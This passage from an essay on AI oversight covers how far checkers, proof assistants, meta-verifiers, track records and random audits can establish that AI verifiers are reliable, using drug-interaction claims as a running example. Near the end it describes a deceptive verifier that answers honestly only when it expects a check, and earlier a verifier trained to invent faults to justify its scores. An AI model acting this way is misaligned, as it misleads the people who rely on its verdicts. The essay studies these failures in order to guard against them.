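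The limit is less severe where the relevant part of the world has a full record. If a registry lists every trial of the two drugs, a program can find them all and expose the omission, though the result is exhaustive only for registered trials. Yin allows for this by tying every guarantee to limits stated in advance. Many safety claims go beyond any such record, such as the claim that no other drug interferes or that no study has found harm.

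### A sound checker with the wrong problem

Yin also tested a system for mathematics problems that paired a language model with a checker based on SymPy, a program for algebra. The model split each problem into subproblems and solved them, the checker examined the results, and the system combined them into a final answer. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the whole system got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs. The language model alone got all 20 right every time.

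The language model sometimes gave the checker subproblems that did not match the original problem. In other cases the model, rather than the problem, set the condition the checker had to verify. Combining the results could also corrupt a correct solution. In one case the system gave the range from −1 to 1 instead of the correct range from 0 to 1. Checking each step could not have caught this error, but an additional check of the final answer did.

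This is modest evidence from a single-author preprint. The mathematics test was small, the author wrote the checker's 42 tests, and the case studies used a single family of models. The model alone scored full marks, so the system could at best match it, and it did worse. The results do show that a system can be incorrect even when its checker is correct.

SymPy's algebra was a good anchor for the problems it received. The fault lay in turning the original problem into something SymPy could check, so Yin stretches the word "anchor" by attributing every failure to it. The strategy requires someone to translate the claim into a checkable form, choose the right component and combine the verdicts, and any of these tasks may need broad judgment.

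### Translating the claim

A proof assistant can check a statement only in its formal language, so a person or, increasingly, a language model must first translate the original sentence. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested eight translation systems on reasoning steps from mathematics problems. They altered correct steps to make them false, had the systems translate both versions into Lean, and then searched for proofs. If a false step became a provable statement, the system had changed its meaning, which they call silent correction.

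One problem assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and had 45 in its conclusion. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step false. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, then treated x as a natural number, though it had correctly treated it as a real number in the original. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable, and Lean's kernel would have correctly accepted the proof.

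All four models trained specifically for the task often made silent corrections, turning false steps into provable statements. Those that translated correct steps best were also the most likely to do this. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less often. The test detects only some unfaithful translations, because the translation of a true step can also be true but mean something else.

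Changing the order of a few words can change what a statement means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a highest value. "Some point is at least as high as every other" expresses the theorem, but "for every point there is one at least as high" is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself. Similarly, "some dose of drug B is safe for every patient" and "every patient has some safe dose of drug B" use almost the same words, but a hospital that confuses them could harm a patient.

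Everyday words may also have more than one translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that people use "positive" to mean either "above zero" or "zero or above". Translating words such as "safe" and "raises" requires many more decisions about meaning.

One response is to check the translation too. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to score whether the formal statement keeps the original's objects, assumptions and direction of implication, and accepts the statement only if the scores are high enough. This is an L0 check on Yin's scale, and it relies again on the kind of verifier that the proof checker was meant to replace.

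Even a faithful translation describes the world only through a model of it. Paulson considers this a minor worry in mathematics, where the definitions are mostly given, but a major one for real-world problems. He complains that computer security researchers have often chosen definitions that favour the result they wanted. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) similarly notes that a proof of a program's safety is about a mathematical model of how the program runs. A correct proof about the level of drug B may be useless to the patient if the model leaves out the kidneys.

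### Choosing a component and combining the verdicts

A system can choose the wrong component even if the sentence is clear. In VeriFin, the language model's plan decides which figures the program looks up. Hall and colleagues found right answers for 2025 that VeriFin had rejected because it checked them against figures for 2026. In another case, it treated the value of property after depreciation as the value before depreciation and made an unsuitable adjustment. Z3 correctly solved the problems it received.

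These mistakes led to false rejections, but they could also let wrong answers through. If the answering model and the planning model both misread the question as being about 2026, the lookup would confirm the wrong answer. No such case appeared in the tests, but different models often make the same mistakes, and a prover could phrase its claims to encourage them.

Combining verdicts looks mechanical, because a program can simply require all the checks to pass. Suppose the five parts of the drug claim really do imply the whole claim. If the claim is false, at least one part is false too, and the probability that all five checks pass is at most the false-pass rate of the check on that part. The guarantee for the whole claim is therefore

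false-pass rate of the whole ≤ largest false-pass rate among the parts.

If the registry lookup accepts one false statement in a thousand but the person who judges the trial's quality accepts three bad trials in ten, a false claim could pass the whole check up to 30 per cent of the time. Making the registry lookup perfect would not lower that limit. An honest prover also has to pass all five checks. If each check independently accepts a true statement 95 per cent of the time, all five accept a true claim 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

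This calculation assumes that the five parts imply the claim, and they may not. A sound trial can produce a misleading result by chance, or six later trials may contradict it. Deciding what else would have to be true for the claim to follow takes knowledge of pharmacology and of how trials go wrong.

The verdicts may not be equally strong, either. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that used AI to design verified hardware. The project used Lean to check the step from the specification to the design files. For two later steps it had to use a different kind of program, one that tests whether two circuit descriptions are equivalent, because no general tool could bring those descriptions into Lean. The paper states which checker covered which step, so readers can judge the weaker checks separately, which a single "verified" label would not have let them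 do.

A missing verdict can also look like a pass. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia software that adds safety checks to language models. When Yin turned on the fact-checking setting but left the component that does the checking off, all 30 contradictory statements passed without a warning.

### Are the remaining tasks easier to audit?

Defenders of narrow components can accept all of this and reply that the remaining judgments are smaller than the original one. A mathematician can often read a one-line theorem and tell whether it is the intended claim, even if its proof runs to thousands of lines. An accountant can check VeriFin's 59 metric definitions once and use them for many companies. When VeriFin rejects an answer, it identifies the figure, formula or claim that caused the conflict, so a reviewer knows where to look. A language model acting as judge may also give reasons, but those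 reasons may not be what caused its verdict.

The reply is strongest for tasks that recur. Thousands of questions about operating expenses share one definition, so it is worth examining carefully, and every later user benefits from any correction. Claims about individual patients have less in common. Deciding whether a trial in healthy volunteers applies to a 70-year-old with kidney disease is a smaller task than reviewing all of pharmacology, but it takes much of the same knowledge.

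Small tasks can also be hard to check. Kimina's error was one wrong type for one variable. A reader who knows no Lean would have missed it, and a dishonest translator could hide a similar change in a much longer statement. Anyone who relies on audits should measure how often the auditors find such changes, as Cornish and colleagues did for automatic translators.

### Abstention and its price

Narrow components leave many claims undecided, and how a system handles those claims matters as much as the accuracy of its tools. A small simulation of a rule-based source checker shows how much such a checker can let through. Each citation started with 100 points and lost some for its age, an unreliable website or signs of conspiracy theories. The checker rejected citations whose score fell too low and accepted the rest.

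In a run with about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated citations, the checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated. It accepted the other 33 fabricated citations along with all the genuine ones, so only 59 per cent of those it accepted were genuine, not much better than the 48 per cent in the whole set. The test was artificial, and the fabricated sources differed in age from the genuine ones, so the exact figures matter little. Fabricated health claims without obvious warning signs often passed.

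VeriFin has the opposite strength from the source checker, because it accepts an answer only after finding support for it, while the source checker accepted anything it had no reason to reject. A developer can avoid the source checker's main weakness by adding a third verdict, "unresolved", for citations that break no rule but lack support. The checker then accepts fewer citations, but its acceptances are more trustworthy.

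Abstention can also be partial. In a study of fictional medical cases, Yin used the Alvarado score, an established points system for suspected appendicitis. When test results were missing, a program calculated the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. One patient's range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a language model's confident diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9. Even a score of 7 indicated a high risk, so the program could give a verdict without the missing blood count.

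Suppose a hospital receives 100 claims about drug interactions, and its tools can settle 20 of them. If all the claims take equally long to judge, a pharmacist who judges the other 80 has a fifth less work. In practice the tools will probably settle the easy ones, so the pharmacist's work will fall by less than that. If the hospital treats "unresolved" as "probably fine" because the pharmacist is busy, its coverage rises to 100 per cent, but it loses the protection it had when the tools could abstain. A dishonest prover would then make claims that the tools can't settle.

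## How can anyone tell whether a knowledgeable verifier is reliable?

If a hospital sends its unresolved claims to a pharmacist or a large model, it relies on a verifier whose reasoning it may not be able to follow. The hospital needs evidence of the verifier's reliability that it can judge without knowing pharmacology or redoing the verifier's work. Courts have looked for this kind of evidence for more than a century.

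### Juries and expert witnesses

In 1901 Learned Hand, later a well-known American judge, asked how a jury can decide between two experts whose experience is "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". A jury hears experts because it lacks their knowledge, and for the same reason it can't tell which of them is right. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* calls this the fundamental paradox of expert evidence and points out that judges face it too, since they must keep misleading testimony from juries. A jury may rely instead on how credible a witness seems, but Saks (2023) considers this "more of an illusion than a solution".

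*Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (Brewer, 1998) describes a hypothetical case in which two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve people with no training in mathematics listen to both groups and decide. Brewer finds the way courts handle scientific evidence disturbingly similar. Jurors who can't follow the science choose between experts by their credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer calls such choices "epistemically arbitrary" because the jurors have no good reason to think these choices lead to the truth. In Brewer's view, only someone who understands the aims and methods of science can avoid choosing arbitrarily.

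A proof checker could in principle settle the dispute about Wiles's proof if someone translated it into a formal language, but a jury deciding whether drug A raised the level of drug B in a patient has no such tool.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman is less pessimistic. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether novices can have good reason to believe one expert over another while remaining novices. He considers five sources of evidence:

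- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- credentials and other experts' assessments
- signs of interest or bias
- past track records

A layperson will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because only specialists can check most of the premises. A juror can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater knowledge, but warns that a well-coached witness can give quick, smooth replies without knowing more. Debaters trained to persuade a judge pose the same problem.

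Agreement is useful only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The evidence that X's opinion provides for H is the ratio

Pr[X believes H | H is true] / Pr[X believes H | H is false].

If X is right 80 per cent of the time about claims like this one, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A juror who started out undecided should now be 80 per cent confident. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the juror multiplies by

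Pr[Y believes H | X believes H, H is true] / Pr[Y believes H | X believes H, H is false].

If Y is as good as X and worked independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another factor of 4, and the juror's confidence rises from 80 to 94 per cent. If Y believes whatever X says, the factor is 1 and the juror's confidence stays at 80 per cent. Goldman shows that the factor is also 1 if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. A juror therefore has to know how the experts formed their opinions before counting how many agree. Correlated errors make a panel of language models hard to interpret for the same reason.

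Credentials show that established experts considered someone competent, so a layperson who relies on credentials has to trust the people who awarded them. This is a small version of the verifier regress. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions award many credentials even though the expertise behind them is doubtful.

A layperson can often use evidence of an expert's conflicts of interest without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to bias, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. An expert with no conflict of interest may also not know the subject, and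 an outsider will have trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares.

### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best source of evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current answer may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a claim can be inaccessible to novices at one time and obvious to them later. For example, most people today could only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer that the astronomer knows something, without knowing what it is.

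The same reasoning applies to repairs and treatments, because a novice can see afterwards whether they worked, for example by checking whether the air conditioner runs. Goldman adds that experts often choose among a huge number of possible answers, such as all the medicines a doctor could prescribe, so lucky guesses are unlikely.

With yes-or-no predictions, luck matters more. Suppose a specialist predicts for 20 patients whether drug A will raise their level of drug B, and gets 15 or more right. Someone tossing a coin would do as well about 2 per cent of the time. But if 100 people toss coins, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one does this well. A hospital that picks the specialist with the best record out of many should therefore test that specialist's predictions again on new patients.

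A track record can make someone look more skilled than they are. A doctor who treats only colds will have an almost perfect record, because colds go away by themselves. So Goldman asks whether treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, and a layperson may need help to make that comparison. Track records may also be unavailable. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often a witness has been right.

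These difficulties are less serious if a few records are enough to get started. Once laypeople have established that certain experts are good, those experts can train and assess others. Credentials then have some value, because the chain of certification goes back to successes that a layperson could observe. Their value depends on how well the experts pass on their skills and how strictly they assess.

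### When the instrument is in doubt

People don't need to test their eyes before watching an eclipse, but in some scientific disputes the observation depends on an instrument, and people also disagree about whether the instrument works.

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that he was detecting gravitational waves about seven times a day from the vibrations of a large aluminium bar in his laboratory. Other physicists doubted it, partly because the universe would have to burn up quickly to produce so much radiation. Six other experiments found nothing, but Weber found fault with all six, and his critics found fault with five of them.

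The sociologist Harry Collins used this case to illustrate what he called the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but physicists need a good detector to find out whether the correct result is "waves" or "no waves". Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, summarising Collins's interviews, reports that the physicists also judged each other's work by reputation, the prestige of a university and even nationality. Brewer's jurors use similar signs, but the physicists were themselves experts.

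The usual way to avoid this circularity is calibration, or testing the instrument on a case where the answer is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its wavelengths. If it correctly shows the Balmer series, a familiar pattern of lines in hydrogen's light, physicists have more reason to trust it on an unfamiliar substance. Some of Weber's critics calibrated their bars with electrostatic pulses and persuaded him to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his.

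Calibration works only if the test signal affects the instrument the same way as the real one. One physicist objected that an electrostatic pulse acts on one end of Weber's bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. Collins argues on his website that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the electrostatic calibration. By 1975 most physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong. In Collins's view, calibration helped end the dispute only because it limited how physicists could interpret the results.

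Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thinks calibration deserves more credit. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, he regards it as a reasonable way to validate results independently of their interpretation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he argues that the search for gravitational waves isn't typical of physics. Collins partly agrees, granting that the similarity between test signal and real signal is usually too obvious for anyone to question. He also denies having claimed that Weber's critics were irrational. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) treats the dispute as both social and evidential.

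Calibrating a verifier on known cases can show whether it is reliable on unknown ones, if the two are similar enough. Whether they are similar is itself a claim about the world, but it is often easier to judge than the original question. A physicist can see that light from hydrogen and light from an unfamiliar substance pass through the same spectrometer in the same way. It is less clear what makes two claims about drugs similar for a language model.

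### Testing fact checkers against known answers

To calibrate an AI verifier, a developer gives it claims with known answers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 fact checkers on whether a given document supports a statement. They drew 1,749 items from 14 existing test sets, which came with the verdicts of human annotators. Before relying on those verdicts, they looked for mistakes in them:

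1. Four language models judged every item. On 40 per cent of the items, at least one of them disagreed with the annotators.
2. Three model judges examined the reasoning behind these disagreements and kept only the cases where it seemed complete, coherent and sound. That left 344 items.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these items and decided whether the model or the annotators had made the mistake.

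They found 117 wrong labels and 159 items too ambiguous to have a single correct answer. The model was clearly wrong on only 68. In one ambiguous item, the right verdict depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document didn't mention. Even the two researchers initially agreed on only 52.4 per cent of the items.

The corrections changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, behind three larger models that it had seemed to beat. The top model and the bottom four kept their places.

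Wrong labels also limit what a test can show about a very good verifier. If 6.7 per cent of the labels are wrong, as in this collection, a verifier that makes no mistakes scores 93.3 per cent, while one whose only mistakes are the annotators' scores 100 per cent. A developer who chooses the verifier with the higher score would therefore choose the worse one.

The procedure could find a wrong label only if at least one of the four models disagreed with it. Nobody looked for mistakes in the other 60 per cent of the items, so any error shared by the annotators and all four models would have remained in the corrected test. The method may also favour verifiers that resemble those four models, since it corrected labels only where they disagreed. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the comparison for a similar reason.

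As with VeriFin and company filings, even a correct label shows only what a document supports, and the document may be wrong.

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a researcher needs the right verdicts, and another fallible judge usually has to supply them. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, calls this a measurement regress. In a pilot with 100 programming problems, the false-positive rate of the same panel of language models differed by about 40 percentage points between collections of problems. Kadaboina suspects that the quality of the reference solutions explains much of this difference, because a correct verdict can count as a mistake if the reference solution is faulty. But the pilot can't rule out that the instructions to the models also suited one collection better than another.

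Kadaboina proposes that AI systems attach a record to each important claim, showing its source and how to repeat the check. An auditor could then confirm that a quoted blood level matches the laboratory's entry. Kadaboina doesn't claim that the record would show whether the resulting diagnosis is correct, so a hospital would still have to decide how far to trust whoever made the diagnosis.

### A verifier for the verifier

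A meta-verifier checks the verdicts of another verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses one to check verdicts on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a proof checker such as Lean can't check. The system has three levels.

| Level | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A mathematical problem | A proof |
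| Verifier | The proof | A list of faults and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Meta-verifier | The verifier's report | A judgment on whether the faults exist and justify the score |

DeepSeek added the third level to fix a weakness in the verifier's training. At first, DeepSeek rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, so it could give a bad proof the right low score while inventing faults to justify it. DeepSeek then made the reward also depend on the meta-verifier's judgment. On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate.

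But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so some of the improvement may mean only that the verifier had learned to write reports the meta-verifier rated highly.

DeepSeek first trained its verifier on proofs that experts had scored, and it trained the meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' scores for new proofs. To produce these labels, the verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. DeepSeek says that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in its quality checks. The verifier had still learned what counts as a good proof from the experts' earlier scores.

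The meta-verifier has an easier task than the verifier, because someone who reads "line 12 divides by zero" only has to look at line 12. Objections to claims about drugs aren't always this easy to check. A reader can easily check whether a trial left out patients with kidney disease, but needs to know pharmacology to assess the objection that the enzyme in question is unimportant.

Meta-verification of this kind also protects mainly against false alarms. If the verifier overlooks a false step and reports no faults, the meta-verifier has no fault to examine. DeepSeek guarded against overlooked errors by having the verifier read the same proof repeatedly, which helps only with errors it sometimes notices.

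### How many levels are enough?

Suppose each level examines the claim afresh and misses 20 per cent of errors. If the levels miss errors independently, three levels together miss 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of errors.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the errors are ones that no level can detect, for example because all the models learned about drug B from the same mistaken reference work. Each level misses all of these and one in nine of the rest, so it still misses 20 per cent overall. After n levels, the share that remains is

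0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

| Number of levels | Errors left if levels are independent | Errors left with a shared 10 per cent blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the second level removes nearly half of the remaining errors, but the third removes only about a tenth. Adding any number of further levels removes almost no more errors.

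Testing each level separately doesn't reveal the difference, because every level misses 20 per cent of errors in both cases. A developer could instead plant known errors and count how many get past all the levels. This would expose the blind spot only if the developer planted the kind of error that every level misses, and a developer who had learned from the same reference work wouldn't know that those were errors.

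The levels may also be much weaker than in this example. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI systems detect 21 per cent of the errors in scientific manuscripts, although newer models may do better. At that rate, even three independent levels would miss 49 per cent of the errors.

### Letting outcomes decide

A blood test can expose an error that the prover and all the verifiers share, because the level of drug B in a patient doesn't depend on what any of them believe. Track records are valuable because they too depend on what happened rather than on another judge's opinion. If a verifier predicts that drug A will raise the level of drug B in 70 per cent of a certain group of patients, the hospital can measure the actual percentage.

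A forecast can also give a verifier a reason to report its honest opinion. One common method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability it believes. Peer prediction also rewards honesty, but models that share a mistake can score well under it, whereas scoring them against outcomes penalises them all.

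The history of science offers some support for relying on outcomes. Scientists have repeatedly established things that no authority of the time could have confirmed, partly because some ideas solved practical problems or correctly predicted experimental results and others failed. Markets can reward people before the outcome is known. For example, an investor may fund a new treatment years before it reaches patients, expecting to profit if it works.

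AI developers could reward models in a similar way for information that improves a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that drug A will raise a patient's level of drug B. A second model supplies the information that B leaves the body through the kidneys, and the forecaster lowers the forecast to 20 per cent. If the blood test shows no rise, the penalty is 0.04 instead of 0.49, and the second model can receive credit for the difference. The judge who assigns the credit needs only the test result.

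But outcomes explain only part of how science makes progress. Some fields advance for years without new experimental results, and philosophy does so with hardly any experiments. Peer review partly substitutes for outcomes, but reviewers can reward impressive results that later fail to replicate. Science has also relied on people who cared about a question and shared what they found. Rewarding outcomes doesn't ensure this, since a company can profit from a discovery and keep it secret. If AI systems lack this good faith, the history of science is a weaker guide to how well rewarding outcomes would work for them.

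Waiting for outcomes can also take too long or put people at risk. Someone has to take drugs A and B together before anyone can observe whether the combination is dangerous. If the side effect is rare, thousands of people may have to take both before the answer is clear.

### Claims that never resolve

The main objection to track records is that a verifier may be reliable on claims that people can check but not on claims that they can't. A hospital most needs a verifier for claims that people can't check, and the verifier can't have a track record on those.

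Several results from AI research support the objection. Claude Haiku's verdicts were useful on one set of difficult questions but useless on a harder set, although the procedure was the same. Peer-prediction scores were strongly correlated with accuracy in mathematics but negatively correlated with it in general knowledge. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck performed much worse than the best model on claims that required several steps of reasoning. The researchers could detect these failures because they used claims with known answers. A hospital that moved from checkable claims to uncheckable ones could not detect such failures.

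Evidence also suggests that reliability can carry over to new cases. A spectrometer that shows the hydrogen lines correctly usually works on other substances too. DeepSeek's automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments on proofs that the experts had not scored for training. But in both cases the new examples were similar to the old ones, and someone could still check a sample. On balance, the evidence supports trusting a verifier with a good record on further claims of the same kind, but not on a new subject or a much harder type of question.

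How a verifier reasons may show how far its competence extends. *Evaluating expertise* distinguishes "black box" assessment, which considers only the accuracy of past predictions, from "clear box" assessment, which examines what makes an expert accurate. Clear box assessment can help when there is no track record. A pharmacist who bases her predictions on measurements of each patient's kidney function will probably do better with a new drug than one who has memorised a list of known interactions. But a layperson may not know that kidney function matters, so clear box assessment still requires some expertise.

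Deception makes the problem worse. A verifier that wants the hospital to accept a false claim could answer honestly whenever it expects someone to check, and lie otherwise. Its record would be excellent, but it would not show how the verifier answers when it expects no check.

Random audits help when claims can be checked, but only at great expense. Suppose a verifier gives 2,000 verdicts, and the hospital then picks 100 at random and pays a laboratory to check them. If all 100 are right, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the 2,000 are wrong, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. As in the spot-check protocols, the hospital must choose what to check only after the verifier has answered. The result applies only to these 2,000 verdicts, not to later ones. Up to about 60 of them could still be wrong, and a dishonest verifier could lie only about the few claims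 where lies do the most damage.

A random audit can't include a claim that nobody can settle, such as one about a patient who died before anyone took a blood sample. The hospital can test the verifier on similar patients whose blood levels are on record, but it still has to judge whether those patients are similar enough.
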